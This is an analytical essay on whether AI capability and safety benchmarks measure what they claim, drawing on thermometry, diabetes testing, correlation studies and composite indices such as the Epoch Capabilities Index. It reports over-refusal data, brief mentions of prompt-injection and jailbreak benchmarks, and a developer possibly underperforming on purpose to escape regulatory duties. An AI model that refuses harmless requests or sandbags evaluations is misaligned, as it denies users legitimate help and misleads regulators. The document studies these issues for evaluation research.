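A result at or above the cut-off counts as abnormal. The three tests measure different aspects of how the body handles glucose, so they identify overlapping but different groups of people. The two-hour test finds more cases than either of the others. *HbA1c of 6.5% to Diagnose Diabetes Mellitus*, a South African study, likewise notes that relying on fasting glucose alone underestimates how common diabetes is.

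Researchers who compare diabetes tests have to examine both how many people each definition counts and how it classifies individuals. *Effects of diabetes definition on global surveillance of diabetes prevalence and diagnosis* (2015) examined both, using pooled data from 96 population surveys with 331,288 participants. Two tests can give the same prevalence but disagree about who has diabetes. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 adults exceed the fasting glucose cut-off, 60 exceed the HbA1c cut-off, and 30 exceed both. Each test gives a prevalence of 6%, but the tests agree on only 30 of the 90 people who exceed at least one cut-off.

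Doctors can explain many of these conflicts. HbA1c depends on how long red blood cells live, so anaemia, recent blood loss or dialysis can distort it. A genetic variant carried by 11% of Black people in the United States lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 percentage points in men. A man whose result would otherwise be 7.0% might get 6.2%, and the test would miss his diabetes. The association tells doctors to use the glucose tests instead for conditions like these. Glucose tests can also mislead, because glucose varies a lot within one person and a sample that sits too long before processing gives a reading that is too low.

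The cut-offs are based on a harm that doctors want to prevent. High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, a condition called retinopathy. Expert committees looked at how common retinopathy was among people at different levels of glucose and HbA1c, and put the cut-offs near the levels where it became markedly more common. This gave tests with different units a shared basis, and gave doctors a reason for each cut-off other than making the tests agree. The committees still had to use judgement, because the risk rises gradually rather than starting at a single level.

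The tests aren't interchangeable, even though their cut-offs have a shared basis. Most of the evidence that treatment can prevent diabetes comes from people whose two-hour results were raised but below the diabetic cut-off. Doctors have much less evidence that the same treatment helps people whose risk shows up only in fasting glucose or HbA1c.

To diagnose diabetes in a patient without clear symptoms, a doctor needs two abnormal results, either from different tests or from the same test repeated. If two different tests conflict, the doctor considers whether anything could have distorted the result that was above its cut-off, then repeats that test and goes by the repeat. Somebody with two HbA1c results of 6.5% or more has diabetes even if their fasting glucose is below 126 mg/dL. In the terms of the previous section, each test works as a rule-in test once a second result confirms it, even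 if another test is normal. If the tests keep conflicting by a wide margin, the doctor should look for the cause.

### How far AI tests meet the same conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes one family of philosophical views that sets two requirements for a sound measurement. The measurement must fit what theory implies about the quantity, and different instruments must give consistent results. The diabetes case suggests that a well-observed outcome can partly take the place of a theory. The thermometry and diabetes cases both also depended on the thing being measured staying the same long enough for people to study it.

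Ice melted at the same temperature for De Luc in 1772 and for Callendar in 1887. An AI model also stays the same if its developer keeps a copy, but developers replace their models within months. The laboratory trial with novices that used models from mid-2025 appeared in 2026, when newer models were already in use. If evaluators find that a given score on a question test corresponds to a given benefit in the laboratory, they have to ask whether this still holds for the next generation of models. They could create something like fixed points by keeping a few old models and running every new test on them. They could also follow Pouillet and compare an old test with its harder successor on models that both tests can measure, before the old test is saturated.

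Repeatable instruments are the requirement that AI tests come closest to meeting. An evaluator can easily run Regnault's check on a set of questions by rewording them, reordering the answer options or splitting the set in half, and seeing how much the scores change. If they change a lot, the test is a poor candidate for an official measure, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing the model's true capability. But a test that passes could still be consistently measuring the wrong thing. The check takes much more work for a laboratory trial, because each repeat needs new participants and more weeks at the bench.

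Evaluators have nothing comparable to Carnot's theory. The proposal to treat capabilities as hidden properties that explain success across tasks is a candidate, but no established law relates points on a virology test to how much a model would help a novice. Without one, repeated corrections might not converge. Callendar's circular method was harmless because his starting point was already accurate to within a fraction of a percent. The two biology studies with novices disagree by far more than that. Early thermometers also disagreed widely, and physicists eventually resolved the disagreement, but it took them about a century, and AI evaluators don't have that long.

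Data on outcomes could make up for the missing theory, as data on retinopathy did for diabetes. But retinopathy is common enough to count at every level of blood sugar, while nobody has similar figures for biological attacks carried out with AI help, and such figures could only come from disastrous attacks. Evaluators can use a substitute, such as novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks. A pass mark based on that would be better than one chosen for convenience, but someone would still have to argue that success at these tasks predicts success at a real attack. Cyberattacks happen often enough that evaluators may be able to check tests against real outcomes there sooner than in biology.

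The comparison with temperature may also have limits. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on Chang's account, argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. "Bioweapons uplift" may be more like quality of life, because its meaning changes with the threat model. If so, evaluators could hope for an official measure of one kind of help to one kind of attacker, but not of uplift in general.

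If a regulator made an AI test official today, the test would have roughly the status that Thomson gave the air thermometer, a convenient standard with no deeper justification. Such a standard can be enough for laboratories to compare results. But the air thermometer was a safer choice, because most gases gave nearly the same readings and it mattered little which one physicists picked. The choice of AI test can change whether a model is judged to have a dangerous capability, so a rule that names a test should also provide for replacing it. The international temperature scale has had four editions since 1927, and an official AI test would probably need a new edition every year or two.

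## Correlations between benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

Evaluators can see how far AI benchmarks are from the close agreement among gas thermometers by running many models on many benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Several groups did this in 2026, using ideas that psychologists developed in the 1950s for constructs such as personality.

### What the correlations should look like

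A test has construct validity if it measures the concept its designers intend it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters for AI because users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

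The usual check covers both convergent validity, the evidence that tests of the same concept agree, and discriminant validity, the evidence that tests of different concepts agree less. Bean and colleagues write that a test's results should correlate with tests for similar phenomena, and only with those. If a virology test correlates at 0.8 with both another virology test and a test of legal reasoning, the agreement between the virology tests is little evidence that they measure virology specifically.

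Two tests may agree because both use multiple-choice questions and some models are good at that format. This kind of agreement is called a method effect. To detect it, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring every concept by every method and arranging the correlations in a grid, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The two invented sets of results below are for biology and hacking, each tested by multiple choice and by written answers.

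| Pair of tests | Shared concept | Shared format | Results 1 | Results 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology choice, biology written | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Hacking choice, hacking written | yes | no | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Biology choice, hacking choice | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Biology written, hacking written | no | yes | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Biology choice, hacking written | no | no | 0.20 | 0.25 |
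| Biology written, hacking choice | no | no | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Scores on different tests may correlate when the tests share a concept or when they share a format. If the correlation follows format, a biology score reflects how a model handles that format more than its ability in biology. An evaluator who had run only multiple-choice tests couldn't tell which pattern was present.

### Reasoning, knowledge and safety across 48 benchmarks

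Desai and colleagues applied these checks to 56 existing benchmarks. Seventeen covered four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. Benchmark designers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers grouped the benchmarks under shared labels. For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

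The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, and scores on the other four depended too much on whether a model followed the answer format. For example, the instructions for bAbI required a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions. Such a benchmark would have correlated weakly with others because of its answer format rather than the reasoning it tested.

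Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many same-label pairs had correlations near or below zero. The average same-label correlation was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Someone who picks a model for its "safety" could therefore end up with a very different model if they used another benchmark with the same label.

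However, the capability benchmarks failed the discriminant check. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the rest, pairs of benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than pairs with different labels (a difference of 0.00). A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark. An analysis of answers to individual questions also failed to separate reasoning from knowledge.

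Model size could produce this pattern. Kearns argues that size predicts performance so strongly that statistical estimates of separate capabilities often turn into estimates of size. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If their observed correlation is 0.70, the correlation that remains after removing size is

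(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17.

So even a correlation of 0.70 could be very little evidence of a shared specific skill. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and they suggest that later studies should. Doing so might weaken the correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores.

General ability also affects safety scores. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, though sometimes negatively, with capability benchmarks than with one another.

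Benchmark designers can evidently distinguish two concepts when they set out to, as they did with refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, and designers created tests for it because refusal tests missed the problem. With both scored so that higher is better, the average correlation between the two kinds of test was −0.42, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

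### Agreement that comes from the format

The bias benchmarks came closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" is one concept, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree well. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's gender score agreed far better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. The average gap between these correlations was 0.72. Since no correlation exceeds 1, different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias correlated at 0.28 or less on average. A model's gender and race biases may really be related, which would explain some of the agreement within a benchmark, but not the weak agreement between different benchmarks' gender scores.

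The researchers also tested the effect of scoring format across all their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For every pair of benchmarks, they predicted the correlation from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The three formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers that another language model grades. Sharing a format raised the predicted correlation by 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other scoring, the format effect rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared (−0.058).

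The larger figure, 0.526, may partly reflect the difference between refusing requests and solving problems, rather than the grading. All but one of the refusal benchmarks in this comparison use a language model as grader, while the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do not, so the two effects are hard to separate. Replacing the default grader with another left the result almost unchanged, which makes a quirk of one grader an unlikely explanation but doesn't remove this overlap. However, the one exception among the refusal benchmarks uses multiple choice, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal tests. A firmer estimate would need more benchmarks like it that test the same concept in several formats.

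Correlations can also reveal a wrongly labelled benchmark. BBQ describes ambiguous social situations and asks questions that the text doesn't answer. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. A biased model may say John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023 that BBQ results went with reasoning more than with bias. To test this, Desai and colleagues computed

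relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with the proposed concept − average |ρ| with the current concept,

where |ρ| is the size of a rank correlation, ignoring its sign. For BBQ's accuracy score, with reasoning proposed in place of bias, the result was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In the recent commercial releases that Desai and colleagues checked, developers who reported on bias at all used this score as their only bias measure or as one of two.

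The DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark gave a similar figure, 0.14, in favour of knowledge over bias. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the benchmark after seeing in the same data that it correlated with knowledge benchmarks. To check the method, they tried to relabel an over-refusal benchmark as a capability test, and the statistic was clearly negative (−0.52 at best).

Evaluators could run the relabelling test on a dangerous-capability benchmark. If a virology test correlated more with general reasoning tests than with other biology tests, a high score would be poor evidence of biological skill specifically. It might still be good evidence of danger if an attacker lacks reasoning ability.

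Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, before and after October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another more than safety benchmarks did, and this gap was wider among the newer models (0.38, against 0.21 among the older ones), so old, weak models did not cause it. The researchers also warn that their labels are broad and that low correlations among safety benchmarks don't prove the benchmarks are badly designed, since what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the standard.

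### Agent-safety benchmarks and the choice of models

A developer comparing models for use as agents might use only one safety benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines whether another benchmark would rank the models the same way. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks on request.

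| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 |
| R-Judge, AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent, AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 |

The audit also reports a median correlation of 0.22 across five measures, but two of them test general knowledge, so the figure doesn't describe agreement among the safety benchmarks alone.

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm had been −0.64 on seven models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the larger panel of 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Eighteen models are also too few to settle how the two benchmarks are related. Leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. Even if the 18 models were independent, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.45 to +0.48, which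 rules out a near-perfect match between the benchmarks but not a moderate relationship.

The benchmarks can rank the same model very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm (0.89) and the worst on R-Judge's measure of recognising harmless records (0.04). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

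Two tests that covered nearly the same behaviour agreed much better. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests written to get around their safeguards. With 19 models, the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests used graders from the same family of models, but replacing AgentHarm's grader and its measure lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

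*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), an earlier comparison, also found little agreement. It ranked 12 models on each of four benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. However, the benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, so some disagreement was to be expected.

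### Reversals within one topic

Benchmark labels are often broad, so tests with the same label may disagree partly because they cover different subject matter. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem with *BenchBrowser*, a search tool that finds questions relevant to a stated use across more than 20 benchmark collections. For uses that already had a dedicated test, they retrieved other questions on the same topic and ranked eight models on both sets. They kept only the topics where human reviewers had judged the retrieved questions at least partly relevant.

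Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The invented tests 1 and 2 earlier put seven pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, so their τ would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Small sets of questions give unstable rankings, so the researchers also compared the dedicated test with random samples of its own questions, matched in size to the retrieved set. They then calculated

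divergence = τ (dedicated test and its own samples) − τ (dedicated test and retrieved questions).

A large divergence means the retrieved questions change the ranking of models by more than their small number would explain. The divergence was small for some topics, but for others the ranking partly reversed. On Hinduism, models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages.

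Diddee and colleagues inspected the questions and found differences in format, scoring, how designers had interpreted the skill, and whether models had to recall something or apply it. For "solving puzzles", questions from one source had models count coloured objects in a row, while another source included a user's request for help with a crossword. The study covered only eight models, and its explanations come from reading examples, not from experiments that changed one feature at a time. Still, the reversals show that two sets of questions can both match a topic well without being interchangeable.

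### What a weak correlation can mean

A low correlation between two tests of "bioweapons uplift" would not by itself show that either test is bad. The simplest explanation is noise. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models and not chance. Random errors spread out each test's scores without adding anything that the tests share, so they pull the correlation towards zero:

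observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.42 = 0.52. The formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are independent, and it is only approximate for rank correlations.

| Reliability of test 1 | Reliability of test 2 | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.8 |
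|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Evaluators can estimate reliability with the split-half version of Regnault's check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports reliabilities of at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. With reliabilities that high, noise from the choice of questions could lower a true correlation of 0.8 only to about 0.77, so it can't explain correlations near zero. But each model took each test only once, and the split-half method doesn't measure how much scores would change on a second run.

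Correlations also shrink when the models are similar. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across models of all sizes, and the relationship is linear with constant scatter. Among models whose scores on one test vary only half as much, the correlation drops to 0.55, and among those whose scores vary a quarter as much, it drops to 0.32. The models in the study by Desai and colleagues differed enormously in size, whereas a regulator mostly has to judge a few leading models that may all be close to the threshold. Two tests that agree well across the whole market could often disagree about those few.

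Method effects can lower correlations as well as raise them. Desai and colleagues used 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and marked refusals as wrong. One recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 666 of the questions, so it could not have scored above 33.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scored this way, the test measures a model's tendency to refuse along with its knowledge, and it could correlate poorly with a test on which the same model does not refuse. A regulator worried about stolen or modified models would want to measure the model's knowledge with its refusals removed.

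The scoring rule can change a result even when the models' answers stay the same. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test when recognising safe and unsafe records counted equally, but at 0.16 when only recognising safe records counted. On InjecAgent, many models gave some output that the scorer couldn't use. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on 116 of 300 items, so its robustness score ranges from 12.3% to 73.7% depending on how one counts the rest.

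If reliable tests still disagree across a wide range of models and in the same format, the name they share may cover several concepts. "Writing programs", for example, may cover a different skill in each programming language. Of the questions Diddee and colleagues retrieved for writing a function in Python, 87% were relevant, compared with 10% of those retrieved for Go. A coding benchmark made mostly of Python questions could easily disagree with one about Go. Biology tests can differ in the same way, and splitting the concept would then be more informative than looking for one correct test.

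The remaining explanation is that the tests measure different parts of a whole. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which assesses newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. These signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. Psychologists usually assume instead that a hidden trait causes all the test results, so the results should move together. A biological attack requires several stages, and an AI that helps with planning may not help in the laboratory. Tests of these stages could be uncorrelated and still all be necessary. Dropping the item that correlates least with the rest makes sense for a personality questionnaire, but dropping such a test here would leave a stage of the attack unmeasured.

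Evaluators can check for noise by repeating tests, for a narrow range of scores by testing more models, and for method effects by putting the same questions in another format. They need a threat model to determine whether two tests cover separate concepts or separate stages of one attack, because correlations can't show this.

### Missing figures for dangerous capabilities

These studies mainly cover general capabilities and safety behaviour. WMDP is the only test of dangerous capability among the 56 benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues grouped it under "unsafe behaviour" with tests of flattery and of attitudes linked to advanced AI risks. A brief search found no published correlations among biology, cyber and autonomy tests. The general findings give reason to expect format effects and a strong influence of model size in these areas too, but they don't show how large either would be.

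Developers' reports contain some fragments. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four models' scores on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but the top two differ by 0.1 points in biology, far less than the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions. The two parts also share a format and cover different hazards, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms makes them a pair with the same method and different concepts. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either part measures its own hazard well.

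*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares two models on four tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer model did better on all four, with a wider gap on the two that depend most on laboratory procedure. On BioLP-bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the newer model scored 23% and the older one 10%. With only two models, any correlation is either 1 or −1, so these results can show that the gain was larger on some tests than others, but not whether the tests generally agree. The wider gap fits the point in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that WMDP mainly measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out procedures.

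Cyber tests are hard to compare. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that studies differ in the kind of task, the software around the model and what counts as success. One benchmark has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, while in another, agents must turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. Any of these differences could explain why two research groups report different rankings.

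Some of the necessary data may already exist inside companies. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. WMDP is multiple choice and BioLP-bench takes open answers, so running both on a few dozen models would begin to separate the effect of biology knowledge from that of question format. A full version of Campbell and Fiske's design would also put the same biology and hacking questions in both formats. The amount of computing needed would be moderate, since Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end chip for their whole study. But nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial for 50 models, so the relationship between question scores and laboratory results will have to be estimated from very few comparisons.

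## Combining benchmarks into one score

A regulator who uses a composite index doesn't have to pick a single official test, but the meaning of the index depends on how the test scores relate to the underlying concept. Social scientists distinguish two models of that relationship, and the reason for averaging the scores is different in each.

### Scores as effects and scores as parts

In a reflective model, the concept causes the scores, so they should correlate. In a formative model, the scores make up the concept and need not correlate, as with the signs that doctors add up for a newborn's Apgar score. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* gives the formative model as

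F = ΣXᵢ + e,

where F is the concept, the Xᵢ are its indicators and e is an error term. The paper calls this "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or some other authority decides which criteria count, as in professional accreditation.

The right model isn't always obvious. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* concludes that tools for scoring drug withdrawal in newborns don't fit a reflective model, even though withdrawal causes tremors and other signs, which suggests one. It reports that the signs vary so much between infants that they don't all correlate highly.

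In a reflective model, averaging reduces error. Each score reflects the ability plus an error particular to that test, and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose that any two of four biology tests correlate at 0.5 because they share one ability. The reliability of their average is then

4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8,

compared with 0.5 for a single test. Leaving out one test lowers the reliability to 0.75 but doesn't change what the average measures. The calculation fails if the tests share a method effect, because averaging doesn't remove it.

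In a formative model, the weights in an average determine how much a higher score on one part offsets a lower score on another. Equal weights let ten extra points on planning make up for ten fewer on laboratory work, and someone has to justify that tradeoff. Leaving out a part changes the concept being measured. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* therefore rejects agreement among formative indicators as a criterion of validity. The relevant evidence includes whether the indicators cover the concept, how they relate to outside outcomes, and how much the results change when one is missing.

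Adding the parts may also be the wrong way to combine them. Suppose a biological attack has three stages, all of which must succeed. With hypothetical model P, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at two stages and a 10% chance at the third. With model Q, the chance is 60% at every stage. P has the higher average, 63% against 60%. But if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 8% with P and 0.6³ ≈ 22% with Q.

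### Item response theory

Most composite indices for AI assume a reflective model. Their designers often borrow from item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing so that they could compare students who had taken different exams. In a common version, the chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the student's ability, D is the question's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how quickly the chance rises with ability. With a slope of 1, the chances are:

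| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Solving the equation for C − D gives C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, so a score shows how far a model's ability is above or below a test's difficulty. Models with no test in common can therefore be compared if another model has taken both tests. In the invented example below, both tests have a slope of 1 and model Z's ability is set at zero.

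| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | not taken | 1.39 |
| Y | not taken | 40% | 0.98 |
| Z | 50% | 20% | 0 |

Z scored 50% on test 1, so that test's difficulty is also zero. Z scored 20% on test 2, which puts that test's difficulty at 1.39. X scored 80% on test 1, which gives it an ability of 1.39. Y scored 40% on test 2, which gives it an ability of 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. So X ranks above Y, and we would expect Y to score about 73% on test 1.

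The comparison depends heavily on Z's scores. If Z had been unusually well trained for test 2 and scored 40% on it, test 2 would have looked easier, and Y's estimated ability would have fallen from 0.98 to zero without any change in Y's result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, C is the model's score on the index, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and p is the model's expected score on the whole benchmark. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two of them, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

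| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models across a wider range of ability.

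Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and reports a 90% range for each model. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

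Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested an earlier version on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted index explained 81% of the variation on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in the length of tasks that models can complete, a measure that wasn't part of the index, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. The comparison included models held back from the fit. This is some evidence that combining scores reduces error, as a reflective model implies.

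The weights still depend on arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model's answers. The size of a gap between models also depends on the assumed curve. In the table of chances above, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% both count as one unit of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that rates of change are meaningful only on a scale with consistent intervals, which benchmark scores have but the abilities behind them may lack. The thermometers that agreed only at 0 and 100 had the same problem. The issue matters most to people who use the index to detect faster progress, as Anthropic has done with the slope of such an index.

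### The Joint Research Centre proposal

Principal component analysis combines many scores into one without estimating difficulty. An analyst rescales the scores on each benchmark to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. If two benchmarks have a positive correlation r, this component gives them equal weight and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variation, or 80% when r is 0.6.

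*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses this method to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones, a category that matters under the EU's AI Act. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests a basket of MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test AI agents on software and machine learning work.

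Their worked example leaves out the agent benchmarks and covers 33 models. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation, the next for 18% and the third for 6%. The resulting equation is

composite score = Σwᵢxᵢ − 5.25,

where xᵢ is a model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is that benchmark's weight. The table below lists the four weights.

For illustration, GPT-4o was the reference model, so any model scoring at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Among the models that scored lower, Mistral Large came closest.

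| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.697 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.556 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| Composite score | | 0.99 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 before the weights are rounded. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

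Under the proposal, models would take tests in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not count as having high-impact capabilities and would need no further tests. The next stage uses GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage would take the expensive agent tests. All nine models at or above GPT-4o's level in the worked example would have passed these cut-offs.

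The proposal would revise the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months and remove a benchmark once the three most capable models came within one percentage point of its ceiling. By May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already considered HumanEval plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro possibly close to saturation. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5, which left later models little room to improve.

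Removing a saturated benchmark can change which models cross the threshold. Without HumanEval and with the other weights unchanged, Mistral Large moves just ahead of GPT-4o, with contributions of 4.46 and 4.44. A real update would recalculate the weights, and with such a small gap either model could come out ahead. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed HumanEval and recalculated, the old and new rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so only about 18 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. They reasonably call the ranking robust, but a single swap with the reference model is enough to change whether a model crosses the threshold.

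The worked example also contains some bad data, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its token limit before answering. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has the third-highest score on MATH-level-5 (73.3%) but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. This is hard to believe and may be because the researchers filled in a few missing scores statistically. Errors like these affect the benchmark weights as well as the scores of the models concerned.

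A developer might deliberately score low to avoid the duties that come with a high score. The proposal relies partly on reputation to deter this, since customers would also see the low score. It would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's own result override the developer's if the regulator got a much higher score with the same method.

Hobbhahn and colleagues don't claim that the index measures dangerous capabilities. They warn that it is only as general as its benchmarks and models, that nobody has fully shown what the component means, and that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. The six-monthly revisions also make the method harder to adapt to dangerous capabilities. A rising threshold suits a category defined by the most advanced models, which a model can leave when better ones appear. But a model that could help a novice make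 a virus in 2025 can still do so after newer models overtake it.

### Separating capability from model size

Kearns examines why two common ways of estimating capabilities from benchmark scores measure model size instead. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, attribute scores to hidden capabilities and measurement error. They leave out model size, so the main capability they find is close to an estimate of size. Observational scaling laws, the technique that Hobbhahn and colleagues adapted, extract capabilities through principal component analysis and use them to predict other results. Their main component also tracks size. Because they don't account for measurement error, peculiarities of the chosen benchmarks can be mistaken for capability.

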